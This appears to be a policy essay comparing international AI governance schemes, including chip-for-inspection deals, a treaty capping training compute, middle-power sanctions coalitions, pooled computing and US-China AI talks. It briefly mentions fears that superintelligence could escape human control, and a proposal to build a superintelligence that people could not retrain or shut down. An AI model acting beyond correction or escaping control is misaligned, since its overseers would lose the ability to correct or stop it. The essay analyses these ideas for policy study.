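| Treaty against superintelligence | the United States and China | training runs, chip clusters and some research | a technical body, plus the parties' own intelligence services | sanctions, then disruption of its project |
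| Middle-power coalition | states with a fifth of the world's output and population | dangerous AI research and development | inspectors under a treaty like the one above | trade penalties, up to complete economic isolation |
| Pooled computing | any willing states, perhaps European ones | large-scale AI work outside shared sites | an international organisation and its members | loss of models, then of computing power |

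### Chips in exchange for inspections

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge proposes an International AI Agency that would set safety standards, inspect data centres, and help members build skills and computing infrastructure. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, the countries that produce leading chips would sell large quantities only to states the agency had found compliant.

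Suppose Kenya wanted 50,000 leading chips. It would pass a law requiring developers to report large training runs, protect their models' weights and submit to safety tests. The agency would check compliance, at first using published documents and remote measurements, and later perhaps by visiting data centres. Kenya could then import the chips. If it allowed a secret training run, deliveries would stop until it corrected the violation.

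The agreement would need few founders, because the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea dominate the supply chain. Belfield expects them to enforce it partly out of self-interest, since a country with strict rules of its own would not want to supply a "compute haven" that attracted developers with weak ones. The agreement would appeal to minor states because they could earn access through their conduct, whereas American licences depend mostly on where the buyer is.

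Belfield expects progress to take years or decades. The IAEA did not agree on its model rules for inspections until the early 1970s, more than a decade after its founding. If the computing power needed for a given model falls even threefold a year, it will fall about 59,000-fold in ten years, and an agreement covering large numbers of chips would then miss many dangerous models. Even now, such an agreement would do little against a group with sixteen chips. Belfield also thinks China would probably stay out at first, which would leave Huawei free to supply anyone the agency rejected.

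### A treaty against superintelligence

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) go much further in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and fear that superintelligence would escape human control and kill everyone. Their draft agreement follows earlier ones, such as *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), which also drew on the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties.

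The United States and China would form an executive council, which could later admit other states. The draft sets three limits:

- Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP.
- A training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP needs approval and monitoring.
- Any group of chips more powerful than sixteen H100s must be in a monitored site.

At 40 per cent utilisation, sixteen H100s take 18 days to perform 10²² FLOP and five years to perform 10²⁴. A laboratory could therefore train AlphaFold 2 without seeking permission. Training Evo 2 took more than twice the draft's compute limit, though the draft allows for exceptions for specialised systems that are safe.

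Unlike most of these proposals, this one sets a chip limit low enough to matter for misuse. Even compressed to half a byte per weight, the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro needs eighteen H100s, so a gang could not legally run it outside a monitored site. But GLM-5.3 Flash fits on a single server, and a gang that ignored the law would need only three servers to run Kimi. Three servers draw perhaps 20 kilowatts, far too little for a satellite to detect, so inspectors would depend on sales records and informers.

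Training methods would also keep improving. If the computing power needed for training fell to a sixth of its previous level each year, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in two years would match one of 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP today, which is more than GPT-4 took. The draft therefore restricts research on better algorithms too. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, and governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers. They call the restriction regrettable, though many scientists would object to it more strongly.

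Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, only member states could own or run large numbers of AI chips. They expect most small states to join once they understood the danger, and would offer the rest security and access to AI infrastructure as encouragement. States that refused would face export controls and then sanctions, and a state that still pursued superintelligence could face sabotage or harsher measures. Nearly every country would need to join, because if only the United States and China stopped, Scher and colleagues estimate that the next country would catch up within a couple of years. They accept that the political will does not exist yet, and suggest starting with measures that build openness and trust.

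### Starting without the leaders

Middle powers could also try to bring the leaders in. Under one such plan, an agreement would take effect once its members accounted for at least 20 per cent of both world economic output and world population. The members would then stop exporting AI hardware and software to outsiders and restrict imports of their AI services. If an outsider crossed a published line in AI research, all the members would impose the same penalty at once, so that the outsider could not single one out for retaliation. Crossing each further line would bring a heavier penalty, and in extreme cases members would claim a right of self-defence.

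The European Union and India together would just meet both conditions. Rich countries would find the population condition harder to meet. The EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia together have only about 9 per cent of the world's people, so they would need India or several other large developing countries to join, and those countries could insist on a share of the benefits.

The coalition would have some power over the leaders, since it could include the Netherlands, home of ASML, and South Korea, home of two of the three makers of high-bandwidth memory. But each member would gain by free-riding, letting the others sanction the United States while its own companies kept trading, and Washington could offer any of them a private deal. Japan and much of Europe also rely on American forces for their defense. The plan looks most useful early, while members have to give up little.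 A leader that believed it was months away from superintelligence might accept almost any trade losses to get there.

### Pooling the chips

The most centralised plan would put most of the world's frontier computing power in a few monitored sites under an international organisation. The organisation would develop models and let members use them for approved purposes. It would gradually return computing power to members under quotas based partly on population and need.

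The plan spreads the power to stop AI work much more widely than the power to do it. A minority of members, perhaps 30 per cent, could switch off a site remotely, so a superpower could not protect a dangerous project by winning over half the members. In an organisation of 100 states, any 30 could shut one down, however small. This gives small states influence, but the United States seems unlikely to hand over its best data centres on those terms. Members might also abuse the switch in an unrelated dispute.

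The plan is modeled on the European Coal and Steel Community, which put the coal and steel industries of six countries under a common authority. France proposed it in May 1950, and it was operating by August 1952. That speed is encouraging, but the six countries were all in Western Europe, shared an enemy and had American support, whereas the United States and China are each other's main rival.

### What the leaders have in common

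Neither leader would gain if a cult made a pathogen with a downloaded model, and the two have cooperated when less was at stake. Rivals have worked together on such dangers before. In 1991, as the Soviet Union was breaking up, Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar persuaded Congress to fund a programme to help secure and dismantle Soviet weapons. Over the next two decades it helped deactivate more than 7,600 warheads. It also paid for guards and fences, and found civilian work for weapons scientists who might otherwise have sold their skills. In 1994 an American team flew about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium out of Kazakhstan with its government's agreement.

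A programme modelled on US funding to secure Russia's nuclear weapons in the 1990s might pay for poorer countries to guard their data centres and share warnings about groups buying chips. The precedent is limited, because Russia was short of money then, unlike China today, and most of the cooperation had ended by 2015 as relations worsened.

The American and Chinese governments held their first official talks on AI risks in Geneva in May 2024. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, they agreed to start a new round of talks on AI safety. Former American officials saw the talks as a chance to learn about China's progress and weaknesses (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system for alerting each other to AI incidents. The two sides kept chip export controls out of that discussion (Stanciuc, 2026, *The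 US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*).

Later that week, according to China's account of the meeting, President Xi told President Trump that their countries could jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI (Stan, 2026, *‘Always under human control’*). This is the closest the talks have publicly come to addressing third parties. The passages on AI that *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes from the two governments' summit statements mention risks, benefits and a channel for incidents, but not terrorists or other non-state groups.

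The U.S. and China planned to meet again in November. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) reports that Bessent wanted the meeting to cover testing before release and human oversight. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that, as of 17 November, the talks had not yet taken place and neither government had said who would staff the AI incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

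Open-weight models make the common interest harder to act on. Beijing presents them as a way to share AI with the developing world. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July 2026 with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. If China held back its most dangerous models, it would make terrorism a little harder everywhere but lose some of its appeal to those countries.

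A narrower agreement may be easier to reach. Roytburg reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested to the UN Security Council that governments start with rules everyone could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. A 1972 convention already bans the weapons themselves, but it has no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly violated it on a huge scale. A new ban would add little unless it required governments to do something specific about their own laboratories, AI companies and cloud providers.

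The Security Council has imposed similar duties before. Resolution 1540, passed unanimously in 2004, requires every state to outlaw the acquisition of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons by non-state groups and to control the materials. A similar resolution could require every state to make cloud companies check their large customers. Poor states might need help carrying it out. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a finding that 94 per cent of countries have no national oversight of "dual-use" research, which could serve both medicine and weapons.

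### What small states could get

Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that non-proliferation depends partly on whether countries can get a technology's benefits without its dangerous parts. AI's benefits can be separated in this way fairly well. Whereas a country that wants its own nuclear power needs a reactor, a hospital can use a model running on someone else's chips to help read X-rays.

| Offer | What the small state gains | Main weakness |
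|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed access to leading models | the benefits of AI without the cost of training it | the supplier can cut it off within hours |
| Data centres on its soil | investment, and chips that are hard to take back | they may attract attacks |
| Shared revenue or computing time | a benefit even for states too poor to host a data centre | the companies' home governments must agree |
| Security assurances | less need for an AI programme of its own | the protector may not act |

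Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, proposes that democratic middle powers such as Britain, Japan and South Korea bargain for access to American models, because the United States needs their help against China. They should demand the same commercial terms that American companies get, and comparable access for their armed forces. They could also host secure data centres in return for guaranteed access, and buy shares in the AI companies. The more their own businesses used the models, the more revenue an AI company would lose by cutting them off.

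Access to AI models might be enough to keep small states prosperous. AI creates value when someone combines it with factories, expertise and customers, and most of these are outside the United States. If several companies sell similar models, competition should also keep prices down. This is plausible while the companies compete, but less so if one company or government gets far ahead.

Forethought's most awkward advice is that middle powers should be willing to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead if the United States withholds its models. That threat might influence the United States if the Netherlands made it. Kenya and Bolivia have nothing comparable to withhold, so they would depend on an agreement that benefited every member.

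One possibility is a levy like the "1% AI" mechanism that a French government commission proposed in 2024, through which countries would fund computing infrastructure for the developing world. One per cent of the roughly 20 million AI chips shipped by the end of 2025 is 200,000, or 2,000 for each of 100 countries. If they were H100s, each country could run about 40,000 AI agents, or train a model like Evo 2 in a month. A donor worried about misuse would probably prefer to give computing time on chips it could monitor, but the recipient would then be as dependent as before.

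Security assurances have a mixed record. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the Soviet warheads on its territory, and the United States, Britain and Russia promised to respect its borders. Russia broke the promise in 2014, and the other two never promised to fight for Ukraine. Assurances about AI could be narrower and easier to keep. A leading state might promise to provide early fixes for software flaws that its models find, to help after a cyberattack, and not to sabotage data centres that accept inspection. The last promise would matter most to a country that fears attack by a stronger neighbour.

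### Holding a dominant state to its word

All of these offers require the stronger state to keep its word after it no longer needs the weaker one. American policy can change abruptly. The order of June 2026 cut foreign nationals off from Anthropic's strongest models, including customers in friendly countries who had done nothing to cause it.

One remedy is for both sides to deliver what they promised in small steps. Suppose a supplier promises $1.2 billion of chips in return for a year of inspections. If it delivers them all in January, the buyer may expel the inspectors in February. If it delivers $100 million a month, neither side can gain much by cheating in any one month. This works only while both expect to keep dealing with each other. A country on the verge of superintelligence may decide that it no longer needs the next month's inspections or anyone's help.

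Forethought considers giving the middle powers a way to retaliate if the United States withdrew access to its models. American data centres might contain switches that allied governments could use to destroy the centres. Forethought expects this to become possible only after governments understand how much is at stake. The switches would create new dangers, since hackers might find them or an ally might use one by mistake.

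As a last resort, Forethought suggests that the United States build its promise into the superintelligence, designing it to refuse any order to attack the middle powers or violate their sovereignty. The United States could still grow as rich as it liked. In the optimistic view, it would give up only a power it did not intend to use, in exchange for peace and cooperation.

The United States could still change its mind and retrain the system, switch it off, or build a more powerful one without the restriction. To make the promise binding, Americans would have to rule out all three by permanently handing military and political power to a machine, which Forethought acknowledges might seem insane to them. Foreign inspectors would also find it very hard to verify that the promise was binding. They could examine how the developers had trained the system, but they would have to judge whether all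 the people and other AI systems in the country could ever overpower it.

Forethought expects the middle powers' influence to shrink as the leader pulls ahead, which is a reason to bargain early. Emery-Xu and colleagues give another reason, which is that a government unsure whether it will win the race has some interest in protecting the losers, and this interest weakens as it becomes surer of winning.

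### Hierarchy and the compute gap

The oldest objection to the NPT is that it allows only some countries to have the bomb. The Indian politician Jaswant Singh called this "nuclear apartheid" in 1998, and Emery-Xu and colleagues see no way to avoid a similar division if only some countries may develop transformative AI. Pakistan made the same complaint about AI at the Security Council in September 2026, warning that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology" (quoted in Roytburg).

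Belfield replies that American export controls already create a hierarchy, and that an agreement would at least let a country move up. This is a fair answer to a government that can afford the inspections, but it is less persuasive to one that can afford neither the inspections nor the chips.

The treaty against superintelligence is fairer in one respect, because its limits also apply to the United States and China. But Emery-Xu and colleagues found no clear case in which major powers accepted limits verified by inspection on a powerful military technology that had no substitute. The major powers accepted the ban on biological weapons more easily because they regarded nuclear weapons as more useful. The agreement that restricts the United States and China most may therefore be the hardest to get them to sign.

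Limits that apply equally can also preserve an unequal starting point. The United States has received about 72 per cent of the world's AI compute since 2022 but has roughly 4 per cent of the world's people. If everyone stopped building tomorrow, this gap would become permanent. Quotas by population would close it, but they would cut the American share to about an eighteenth of its present size, which no American government is likely to accept. A more modest rule could reserve part of each year's new chips for poorer countries. The world's computing capacity grows so fast that the early shares would soon look small, so the rule would have to continue for many years.

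### States that deal with both sides

Singapore, Malaysia and the Gulf monarchies profit from the rivalry between the United States and China. They can attract companies from both countries, and each power treats them better for fear of losing them to the other. If an agreement made them choose a side, they would lose customers and influence. Belfield expects that Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which buy many chips but have no effective regulation of frontier AI, would resent new conditions on their purchases.

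Small states have accepted conditions when the reward was large enough. G42, the leading AI company in the United Arab Emirates, agreed to remove Chinese equipment and sold its stakes in Chinese companies. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024. Malaysia responded to American pressure in July 2025 by requiring a permit for anyone who re-exports American AI chips.

An agreement against misuse could require less than G42 gave up. Malaysia could rent computing power to both American and Chinese companies, provided it counted the chips, checked large customers and stopped illegal resale. Legitimate data centres would lose little business, but middlemen who depend on smuggling would lose a lot, and some of them have connections in government.

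A joint American and Chinese standard would make such terms much easier to enforce. A country that finds American conditions too strict can now seek looser ones from China, though only for as many chips as Huawei can spare. If both required the same checks on who was using the chips, the buyer could still play them off against each other over price, investment and diplomatic support, but not over the checks.
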